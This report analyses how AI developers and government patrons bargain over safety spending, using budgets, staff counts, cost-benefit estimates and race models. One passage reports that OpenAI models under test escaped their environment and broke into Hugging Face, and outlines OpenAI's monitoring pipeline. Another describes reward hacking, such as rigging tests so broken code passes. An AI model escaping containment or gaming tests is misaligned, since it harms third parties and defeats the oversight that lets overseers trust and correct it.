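# How competing AI developers and government patrons bargain over safety spending

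## The parties, what they bargain over, and the terms used

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI systems of their day. Each has limited money, staff, time and compute, which is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI systems. Developers use some of these resources for capability research, which aims to make systems more powerful, and some to make systems less likely to do harm. They do the latter by testing systems before release, keeping their behaviour in line with human intentions (called alignment), guarding them against theft and watching for misuse. Safety spending, in the broad sense, is everything a developer or government gives up to reduce harm from AI, including accepted delay and forgone revenue as well as money, compute and staff time.

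Other parties influence this division. A rival may launch first, investors expect growth, and chip suppliers expect payment. Governments buy the product and regulate it. Companies and governments also contain factions, which are groups that press for their own priorities in shared decisions. The outcome is a bargain in the everyday sense, since each party has something another needs and can withhold it.

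### Developers and the firms that finance them

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, counts OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta as the best-resourced frontier developers, and estimates that together they probably hold less than half of the world's AI compute. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to twelve months. With gaps that short, a developer may race, meaning it develops faster than it would choose to if its rivals slowed down too.

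Newer and smaller labs also matter because they give dissatisfied researchers somewhere else to go. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites The Economist's count of 29 such labs founded over two years, which had together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35 percent had released a commercial product.

Anthropic's finances are unusually well documented because the company filed a prospectus in October 2026, before it sold shares to the public. The sale on 19 November raised $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The new shareholders have little direct say over safety. Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* as leaving the founders largely in control through a special class of share. But the price shareholders are willing to pay for the stock can affect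 how much it costs Anthropic to finance its next chip contract.

Cloud providers, the firms that rent out data centres, are harder to classify because the same firm often has several roles. Google and Amazon are Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and both also build their own AI models. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, the maker of the competing Grok models, under terms that run into 2029. Both figures are from the prospectus, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

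### Five roles for a government

A patron is a government body that buys, funds or sponsors a developer's work and can attach conditions to it. Governments also influence developers in ways other than patronage, so it helps to distinguish five roles.

A government acts as a buyer when it pays for a product it wants to use. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO 2025). That ceiling is little more than one percent of the $16.3 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026, so the money alone gives such a buyer rather weak leverage over a large developer.

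A funder pays for work that it may never use itself, such as alignment research or a public laboratory. The 2025 awards fall somewhere between buying and funding, because the companies agreed to build prototypes (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

As a regulator, a government sets terms for developers whether or not it does business with them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* mentions several recent state laws that require companies to publish descriptions of their safety practices. At the federal level, Donald Trump has opposed regulation. In September 2026 he hosted technology executives who signed an agreement that encourages internal controls during training, an external auditor and an independent oversight committee. The White House called the agreement morally binding, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to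 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026), but it does not have the force of law.

Governments also control access to classified information. A developer cannot serve intelligence analysts or war planners until officials admit its system to their classified networks, and admission is worth more than the contract price if rivals are still excluded. Biddle reports that all four of the 2025 agreements contain a provision for sharing data in both directions.

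Finally, a government can punish a developer. The US government can do this with a supply-chain risk designation, a finding that excludes a supplier's products from specified government systems and contracts. In March 2026 it made two such findings against Anthropic under separate statutes. A California court struck one down in August, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September by two votes to one (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 18 November the administration was still urging the full appeals court to refuse a rehearing (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). A designation can cost a company far more than one lost contract because it can bar contractors and subcontractors from using the company's product.

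Different offices usually hold these powers, and they can disagree. Anthropic signed the White House agreement the same month that the court in Washington rejected its challenge to the Pentagon's designation.

### What changes hands

The parties bargain over research budgets, compute, release dates and usage restrictions.

A research budget consists of money and people's time. In November 2026 Anthropic began moving more than 100 employees, some of them senior technical leaders, from other work it valued to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports that it had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models.

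*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that splits its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. More compute for safety must therefore come from one of the other two uses. If it comes from serving customers, they lose some service, but new capabilities arrive on the same dates. Taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but makes customers wait longer for better systems.

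In Gan's model, the extra safety compute should come from customers alone if their gains after the period of rapid progress exceed a certain threshold. If their gains are smaller, capability research should contribute as well. With Gan's baseline inputs, moving compute from customers to safety early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75 percent at full speed to 51 percent. If the assumed chance is 25 percent instead, it falls to 14 percent. Because the starting figures are assumptions, the results illustrate the trade-off and do not measure the risk at any real lab.

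The safety share is the fraction of a stated resource that goes to safety, so it depends on which resource is stated. It does not automatically rise when capability research shrinks. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an invented example of pacing, the deliberate slowing of capability research so that safety work can keep up. Capability research falls from 66 to 20 percent of a company's compute, but much of the released compute goes to serving customers, which ends up taking 51 percent of the total.

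Release dates include when a developer trains a model and when its own researchers may use it, as well as the day of the public launch. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and put off the early training of its next one from November to January. It also introduced a 14-day wait before its researchers may use a newly trained model to develop later ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei calling such delays costly. One reason may be that more than 80 percent of the previous quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, a figure Yeni Şafak reports from the prospectus.

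A usage restriction is a supplier's limit on what a customer may do with a model. It can be a contract clause or a technical measure, such as training the model to refuse certain requests. Buyers bargain over both kinds. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a special version with "minimal refusal rates", according to documents that The Intercept (2026) obtained.

Only research budgets and compute are safety spending in the narrow sense. They are resources that can be moved from one use to another, and an accountant could in principle work out the safety share of each. A delay does not move any resources by itself. If a company postpones a launch by six weeks and its staff continue capability research, it loses time on the market and does no extra safety work, though the world may gain some time to prepare. A usage restriction can prevent a particular harm without any extra safety research, and it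 costs the supplier revenue. Delays and restrictions count as safety spending in the wide sense when the developer gives up something of real value to reduce harm, but winning a dispute over contract terms does not mean the safety budget has grown. In Anthropic's November decision, the delay was safety spending in the wide sense, and the reassigned staff were safety spending in the narrow sense.

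### Four terms from the theory of bargaining

An outside option is what a party gets if the negotiation fails. For example, a tenant with a second flat lined up can turn down a rent increase. The better a party's outside option, the less it has to concede, even if it never uses that option.

Hold-up means demanding better terms after the other side has made an investment that it cannot easily redirect. For example, a builder who has already torn out the old kitchen can raise the price of the new one. Yeni Şafak reports that since late 2025 Anthropic has promised to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, which it owes however its business performs. A long contract protects the customer from hold-up only on the terms it fixes. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes Anthropic's warning to investors that cloud providers could favour their own models in pricing, placement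 or access to computing capacity. Companies have to disclose such risks in a prospectus, so the warning is not evidence that a provider has done this.

A commitment is credible when others have good reason to believe that a party will keep it even after it becomes inconvenient. For example, a friend's promise to visit is more credible if she has already bought a non-refundable train ticket. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model firms racing to build AI with human-level abilities. According to a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), when one firm in the model can credibly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors slow down too. A bare promise would not have that effect, because a rival cannot tell it from a bluff. This is why many proposals involve outside evaluators or published accounts of compute.

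An externality is a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on people who did not make it. In the same model, racing creates an externality because a catastrophe harms every firm, including those that stayed out of the race. Because staying out gives no protection, a firm may keep racing even when it expects the race as a whole to do more harm than good.

Credible commitment and externality together explain the appeal of a common rule, a limit that binds every developer at once. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow down together.

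### How the levels connect

Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon show how competition outside an organisation changes what people inside it will concede. Until early 2026, according to Manson and Eastland's *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it’s deemed firm a supply-chain risk*, Anthropic supplied the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had a poor outside option, because with no other supplier available it had to accept the restrictions or do without. Gamereactor's *Pentagon officially labels Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports that the talks then broke down and OpenAI announced its own deal for classified systems. Refusing Anthropic's terms now meant changing supplier, and the defence secretary allowed six months for that.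 A letter to the Pentagon from Senator Warren's office (2026) lists eight companies that had agreements with the department by 1 May.

The order of events fits the theory, but it does not show that the Pentagon would have given way if OpenAI had stayed out. A defence official told Manson and Eastland that the dispute had always been about using technology for all lawful purposes.

Now suppose Anthropic's own safety staff ask its leaders for six more weeks of testing. Recent models bring in most of the revenue, so six weeks is roughly a quarter of the period in which a new model earns most of its money. If a rival launches a better model during those weeks, customers may leave, which makes the delay more expensive. Leaders who would otherwise have granted six weeks may then grant two. This half of the case is hypothetical, though based on real revenue figures, because companies' internal memos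 about such decisions seldom become public.

Rivalry can also strengthen the safety staff's bargaining position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that those companies then take much more interest in those practices. He has an obvious stake in the story, but the mechanism is plausible wherever good researchers have several offers, because a company's leaders are then bargaining with people who can work elsewhere.

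### What outsiders can see

Most of this bargaining happens in private, and budgets are the hardest part to see. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI labs, and proposes publishing how developers allocate compute. Anthropic's prospectus gives the size of its chip contracts, but those contracts do not determine how many of the chips will be used for safety research.

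Contracts, lawsuits and resignations are partly public. The Intercept had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act to get more than 400 pages on the 2025 military agreements. Many pages were heavily redacted, and the documents appeared 14 months after the companies signed. Court cases put more on the record, but each side chooses facts that help it win. People who resign can speak more freely, but each gives only one person's view and rarely provides figures. Singh recounts that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, argued that competition between developers could make safety harder to prioritise.

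The record therefore contains a good deal about usage restrictions and release dates, which people argue over in public, and very little about how compute and staff are divided. It also overrepresents disputes, because there is usually no lawsuit or resignation to report when a safety team gets the extra chips it asks for or a ministry accepts a supplier's restrictions without complaint.

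## How much is spent on safety, and what the figures count

Developers rarely publish a safety budget, so spending estimates rely on partial evidence, such as a company's remark about one monitoring system, a count of job titles or the share of research papers on safety. According to the best public headcount in 2026, specialist safety staff made up about 3 percent of the workforce at four leading labs. The clearest compute figure covers only one kind of work at one company.

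### What developers disclose

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. OpenAI then extended its monitoring of models in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored. Inference means running a model to produce output, which also happens during some kinds of training.

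The cost comes from checking in stages. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the fragment of text a model produces at each step. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use far more compute to examine the model's actions and reasoning. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

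Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the 20 percent applies only to the work the system covers, though a reader who sees only the headline could take it for a fifth of all OpenAI's compute. The article adds that OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the extra compute. Monitoring is compulsory when a sufficiently capable model uses tools during trial-and-error training or evaluations, and whenever Astra, then an unreleased model, uses tools. OpenAI's post does not give the share of the company's compute that this work takes up. If the share were 10 percent, monitoring would add 2 percent to the total, and if it were 40 percent, monitoring would add 8 percent. The figure is unrelated to OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its compute for alignment research.

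Outside experts cited in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the compute used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The estimate leaves out staff time and the research that OpenAI postponed.

Anthropic's reassignment of more than 100 employees in November can't be used to calculate the share of its staff working on safety without knowing how many were already doing such work. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Forgone revenue is even harder to measure, because a company's accounts do not record sales it chose not to make.

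### Counting people

The labs declined to give staffing figures, so the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them. The estimate appeared in March in Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, which Mint also published as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to*. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources, and identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. The four labs had more than 11,000 employees in total, so the people identified made up at most 3.4 percent of staff.

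This fraction is more useful than most comparisons of its kind because both numbers count people at the same companies, but the numerator is rough. Glass.ai looked for people working on alignment, on security and on protecting users' mental health, and it included some temporary fellows and participants in schemes that reward outsiders for finding flaws. It would have missed engineers whose public profiles do not mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low, but none supplied a better one. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, and that the figure of 119 materially understated the number of people whose day job is reducing risk.

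That objection is reasonable, but even if Glass.ai missed half of the safety staff, the true share would still be under 7 percent. A headcount is also a poor measure of compute, since ten researchers with a large allocation of chips may cost more than a hundred without one.

### Papers, grants and grades

An older measure counts publications. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported in 2024 that safety made up 2 percent of AI research worldwide, according to Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. American authors published 172,621 AI papers between 2017 and 2021, and 5 percent of them concerned safety. Among papers by Chinese authors, the share was 1 percent. The number of safety papers worldwide more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2022.

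The count included papers that experts would consider highly relevant to AI safety, using a broad definition that went beyond existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Most of the data predate the frontier companies in their present form. The data also omit unpublished work and do not show OpenAI as a major contributor to AI research. The 2 percent figure therefore covers research published some years ago and cannot be used as a measure of what companies spend now.

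Philanthropic grants are easier to trace individually, but it is similarly hard to decide how much of the money counts as safety spending. Semafor reports that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which includes the observatory, received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The centre studies many questions about technology and security, so counting the whole sum as AI safety spending would overstate the total. Government AI safety institutes usually have their own budgets, which makes government spending easier to find than a company's.

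The best-known comparison of developers, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), uses a different measure. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta received a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety. Of the eight companies with an earlier grade, four had slipped since the winter and only Meta had improved. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) links the report to a wider weakening of the companies' voluntary commitments.

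These grades cannot be converted into spending figures. A company could raise its information-sharing grade at almost no cost by publishing documents it already has. Another could spend heavily on security and keep the details secret. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C in July, and a month later the company took on the monitoring costs described above.

### What counts as safety work

Many tasks make a model both safer and easier to sell. Customers pay for models that follow instructions, and such models are also less likely to do something the user never wanted. OpenAI's August post lists work to stop models from reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without achieving the intended result. A coding model that does this might rig a test so that broken software appears to pass. Alignment researchers worry about reward hacking in more powerful systems, and a software company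 would want it fixed in the models it uses now.

Security has a similar double purpose. Mathur reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Such measures make it harder for criminals or foreign governments to steal a dangerous model. They also protect trade secrets from competitors, and any company with valuable secrets would pay for some of these measures. Content moderation is disputed for a different reason. It reduces harm to users now, but people mainly concerned about losing control of AI may not count it as safety spending.

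A hypothetical example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion in a year, half of it on research. The research budget includes five items that someone might call safety.

| Item in the research budget | Cost ($ million) | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on alignment and dangerous capabilities | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | 700 | 0 | 700 |
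| Monitoring models during training and testing | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Security for models and research systems | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Tools for content moderation | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 1,500 | 100 | 1,500 |
| Safety share of the research budget | 30% | 2% | 30% |

Safety's share of the research budget is 2 percent under the narrow count and 30 percent under the broad count. If a critic divides the narrow total by all of the company's spending, the share drops to 1 percent. All three figures are truthful, and the developer's spending is the same in each case.

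A more principled method would count only spending beyond what the developer would have spent for commercial reasons alone. If customers' demands would justify $600 million of the instruction training, only the other $100 million would count. But outsiders cannot observe what the developer would have done otherwise, and its own managers may not know either. Developers would avoid most of the argument by publishing the items separately each year under fixed definitions. Readers could then decide for themselves which items to count as safety spending and still see whether a given item was growing.

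Ratios between capability and safety spending hide all of these choices. A figure of 2,000 to 1 often comes up in public debate. Calculating it would require the industry's totals for both kinds of work in the same year, and a rule for counting tasks that serve both. Developers do not publish those totals, so the ratio is not usable as evidence unless the person quoting it can give both numbers and their sources. Comparing a safety team's salaries with Anthropic's $417 billion in commitments for chips and servers would be no better, because it would set one year's pay against several years of hardware, some of which the safety team will use.

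### The proposal for one third

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, calls on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least one third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. The proposal is easy to remember, has a clear denominator, which many others lack, and would bind large and small companies in proportion to their size.

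Whether a developer spends one third of its research budget on safety depends heavily on what counts as safety spending. The invented developer above would need about $1,667 million to reach that share. It is almost $1.6 billion short on the narrow count but only $167 million short on the broad one, a gap it could probably close by reclassifying some engineers. A rule of this kind would reward relabelling unless an outside auditor decided what qualified.

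The Glass.ai count gives a rough idea of how far the labs are from the proposed share, although it counts staff and the proposal concerns budgets. One third of 11,000 employees is about 3,700, nearly ten times the number of safety staff that Glass.ai found. If the labs' budgets resemble their staffing, a large gap would remain even after a generous correction for people Glass.ai missed. A lab might also struggle to spend that much well in a short time, because experienced safety researchers are scarce and new ones take time to train.

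### Jones's calculation

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, estimates how much to spend on safety from what people would pay to stay alive. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million when deciding, for example, whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026), which is more than the United States' annual output per person of roughly $86,000. Spread over twenty years, the $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, or nearly 6 percent of output per person. Jones's own rough figure is 5 percent of GDP a year, depending on how effective the spending is.

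The $100,000 is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. How much to spend in practice depends on what the money achieves. Let *x* be spending per person, *δ(x)* the chance of catastrophe that remains after that spending, and *V* the value of a life. In the simplest version, society wants to keep the sum of its spending and its expected loss as small as possible:

*x + δ(x) · V*

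The sum is smallest where *−δ′(x) · V = 1*, so spending should continue until one more dollar buys only one dollar's worth of safety. If *V* is $10 million, the last dollar spent per person should reduce each person's chance of death by one in ten million. In a fuller model, each additional dollar is also harder to give up than the one before.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the initial risk is 1 percent and every $10,000 spent per person halves whatever risk remains. The rule then gives about $28,000 per person, or 1.6 percent of output over twenty years. If halving the risk costs only $1,000 per person, the amount falls to about $6,100, because a little spending already removes most of the risk. If halving it costs $70,000, spending under the rule is zero, because even the first dollar reduces the risk too little to justify spending it. The right amount is therefore highest when spending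 is neither very effective nor nearly useless, and nobody has measured where AI safety research falls in that range.

Jones concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year would be justified under most of the combinations of assumptions he tried, even if future generations counted for nothing. Summaries of his work disagree about the upper end of his range. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, gives the range as 1 to 15 percent of income. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* gives 1 to 8 percent of GDP and converts this to $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year for the United States. The conversion is inconsistent, because if 1 percent is $290 billion, 8 percent is about $2.3 trillion.

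The second post's title refers to orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so it claims that spending should be more than a thousand times higher. If the comparison uses the lower figure, present spending would have to be under $290 million a year. The 373 people in the Glass.ai count would alone cost more than that at $800,000 each, a plausible sum for pay, chips and overheads at a frontier lab. A shortfall that large is likely only if the estimate of present spending leaves out most of what companies spend.

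Jones uses the Covid pandemic as a precedent. He estimates that at its height the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to lockdowns and other public health measures, against a risk of death of roughly 0.3 percent. Most of that cost was lost output, which was not in any government department's budget. By the same standard, Jones's total would include the cost of delaying the release of AI systems as well as research grants, so his figure covers safety spending in a broad sense and is not comparable to a lab's payroll.

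The 1 percent figure is open to question because it comes from expert opinion, as there are no past AI catastrophes to count. Jones answers that even a 1 percent risk justifies economically large measures. But the same reasoning applies to any other danger with a similar chance of killing everyone. If a country faced ten such risks, spending 5 percent of its output on each would take half of everything it produced, so it would have to compare them and fund the cheapest reductions first.

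Another objection, which Semafor mentions, is that some safety research may require building the powerful systems it is meant to make safe. If so, part of the spending adds risk as well as reducing it. In the formula, such spending lowers *δ* by less than it appears to, and could raise it.

The calculation also leaves open who should pay. It counts the benefit to everyone in the country, but most of that benefit goes to people other than the developer that pays, so a company acting in its own interest would spend much less. Counting people in other countries widens the gap. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* extends Jones's model by assuming that countries care about foreigners only as much as their aid budgets imply, and finds that even this modest concern roughly doubles the best level of spending.

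## Why competing developers put resources into speed

Competition gives a developer another reason to underspend on safety, because money and compute used for safety cannot also help it arrive first. Several theorists have calculated how strong this pressure is, using assumed numbers because real budgets are seldom public.

### A race between identical firms

The model below illustrates why firms that all fear a disaster may still run a high risk of one. It is original to this report, uses made-up numbers, and is simpler than any of the published models.

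In this model, each of *n* firms has the same budget and puts a share *x* into speed and the rest into safety. A firm's chance of winning the race equals its speed divided by the total speed of all firms. If it wins, its system causes a disaster with probability *x*. A winner that avoids disaster receives a prize *V*. If there is a disaster, every firm loses *D*, no matter whose system caused it.

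Suppose every other firm chooses *x*, and one firm is deciding on its own share, *y*. Its expected payoff is

*[y(1 − y)V − D(y² + (n − 1)x²)] / [y + (n − 1)x]*

The denominator is total speed. In the numerator, the first term is the prize, which the firm collects if it wins and avoids a disaster. The second is the loss from a disaster of its own or a rival's making. One more unit of *y* adds exactly one unit to the denominator, and a fraction of that kind peaks where the slope of the numerator equals the fraction itself. In equilibrium no firm can do better by changing its own choice alone. Identical firms make the same choice, so *y* equals *x* and the condition becomes

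*(1 − 2x)V − 2xD = (1 − x)V/n − xD*

Multiplying through by *n* and collecting the terms in *x* gives

*x = (n − 1)V / [(2n − 1)V + nD]*

Since every firm puts the same share into speed, *x* is also the chance that the race ends in disaster.

| Loss to each firm from a disaster | Two firms | Three firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (*D* = 0) | 1/3 | 2/5 | 3/7 |
| Equal to the prize (*D* = *V*) | 1/5 | 1/4 | 3/11 |

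For the firms as a group, all of this speed is wasted. If they all cut it in the same proportion, each would keep its chance of the prize and the risk would fall. Two firms with *D* = *V* would each expect nearly half the prize if both put almost nothing into speed, but each expects only a fifth of it when they race.

With four firms, each expects to lose one eleventh of *V*, so all four would prefer that nobody had started. But a firm that dropped out while the others continued would expect to lose more, three elevenths of *V*, because it could no longer win and would still be harmed if a disaster occurred.

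A patron who adds to the prize makes the race more dangerous. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by *V* shows that the prize affects *x* only through *D/V*, so a larger *V* makes that ratio smaller and *x* larger. If a government doubles the prize by promising the winner a large contract, two firms that started with *D* = *V* raise their speed share from 1/5 to 1/4. If *D* is zero, the prize has no effect because the firms have no loss from disaster to weigh against it. A patron who instead paid every firm the same bonus if no disaster happened would lower *x*, since the risk of losing the bonus works like a larger *D*. With the original prize, a bonus of the same size would lower the two firms' speed share from 1/5 to 1/7.

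### What the teams know about each other

In the illustration, only speed decides the race, whereas the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) also includes skill. Each of *n* teams has a capability between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. When *µ* is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, so a team gains little by lowering its safety.

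The teams may also dislike each other. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* times *e* to it. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at

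*s = µ / (en)*

or at full safety if *µ* is at least *en*. Every team makes the same cut, so each still wins one time in *n*. They have all accepted more danger and nobody has gained any ground.

Now suppose each team knows its own capability. The weaker it is, the more it gambles, because safety precautions are all it has to trade for a better score. If everyone's capability is public, the outcome depends on the gap between the top two teams. The leader always wins, and it sets its safety at the size of its lead divided by *e*, which is just enough to make it pointless for the runner-up to undercut it. A narrow lead therefore leaves little room for safety. When *µ* is 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

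| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more hostility between them raise the risk here, and so, surprisingly, does more information. The risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risks.

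Both patterns have exceptions when teams have some information about capability. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes the race safer. With *µ* at 10 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 0.75 percent to 0.04 percent, because only weak teams take risks and five teams are rarely all weak. If skill matters little and enmity is low, publishing every team's capability can be safer than keeping it private. With *µ* at 0.5 and *e* at 0.25, the risk with two teams is 42 percent if capabilities are public and 73 percent if they are private.

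The effect of openness seems to depend on whether firms have an agreement they can join. The teams in this model cannot make agreements, so it would be rash to conclude from it that developers should keep their progress secret. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes trust harder to build. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* studies a race in which firms can pledge to share the winner's gains, and finds that more information about capabilities often strengthens a firm's incentive to join the pledge.

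### How many firms, and how well funded

When another firm joins the race, it may bring new money, or the same money may be split among more firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) treats these cases separately. In its model, firms compete to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom and slows its arrival.

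Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises the risk, because a larger share goes into speed. A merger could therefore make the race safer even if the merged firm had no more money than the two original firms combined. This conflicts with the view competition authorities normally take, that having more firms is good for the public.

The model also has a critical market size, below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the winner. As an invented example, suppose the prize is worth 10, doom is a loss of 30 for each firm, and the chance of doom is 30 percent whoever wins. Winning then has an expected value of 7 − 9 = −2, which is worse than a world without AGI. But the firm expects −9 if a rival wins, so it keeps racing because winning is better than losing by 7.

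Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom, given that somebody reaches AGI, reverses at that cutoff. According to the Harris School of Public Policy summary, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because they let firms spend on safety as well as capability. When there are many firms, extra resources make the outcome more dangerous. One plausible reason is that a firm that expects to gain from AGI has something to protect, while a firm that races only to stop a rival has much less.

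The same grant of compute from a patron could therefore help in one market and do harm in another. Restrictions on chips have the reverse problem, and Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors first and then supporting those that remain. Dziuda also considers a cautious public developer as an entrant. These ideas are hard to apply because nobody can observe the critical size. It presumably depends on how bad a catastrophe would be and how much safety work reduces its likelihood, and experts disagree widely about both.

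The model offers one explanation for why AI companies ask for regulation while spending billions on faster development. A firm that would prefer a slower race, but would lose by slowing down alone, has a selfish reason to want a rule that also binds its rivals. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to any one lab. The model predicts such statements, but a company might also make them out of conviction or to please legislators.

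In Tan (2026), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two players decide when to deploy AGI, and the size of the loss from a catastrophe does not affect their decision. This differs from the illustration above, where a larger loss (*D*) makes firms slow down. Each player in Tan's game compares going first with going second, and the loss cancels out because it is the same in either position. A larger loss still lowers the expected payoff from deployment, so it widens the range of conditions in which both players rush to deploy even though they expect to end up worse off. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

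The two results differ because a firm in the illustration that puts less into speed makes its own system safer, which lowers the overall chance of disaster, while a player in Tan's game who waits merely leaves the other to deploy something just as dangerous. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong forum post by a philosophy teacher, describes the popular version of the second view, that if we don't build it, they will. That argument weakens if a system that loses the race can also cause a disaster, since a firm that stops then removes one source of danger whatever its rivals do. Both the illustration and the model by Armstrong and colleagues leave out this possibility by assuming that only the winner's system can do harm.

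Tan also assumes that second place is worth almost nothing. This may be right for a system that gives its owner military dominance, but it doesn't fit the market in 2026, where several companies a few months apart all earn large revenues. Tan contrasts this result, which concerns a race already under way, with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players choose whether to race at all and can settle on mutual restraint if the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first.

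The two remedies in Tan's game are liability large enough to make the firm that deploys first bear both players' losses and an agreement to share the prize. Tan thinks a smaller disaster that serves as a warning would not help, because the winner would still take everything. OpenAI's two-week pause in training after the Hugging Face break-in suggests that warnings have some effect on real companies, though two weeks is short compared with the lead at stake.

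### Racing against a common rule, in months

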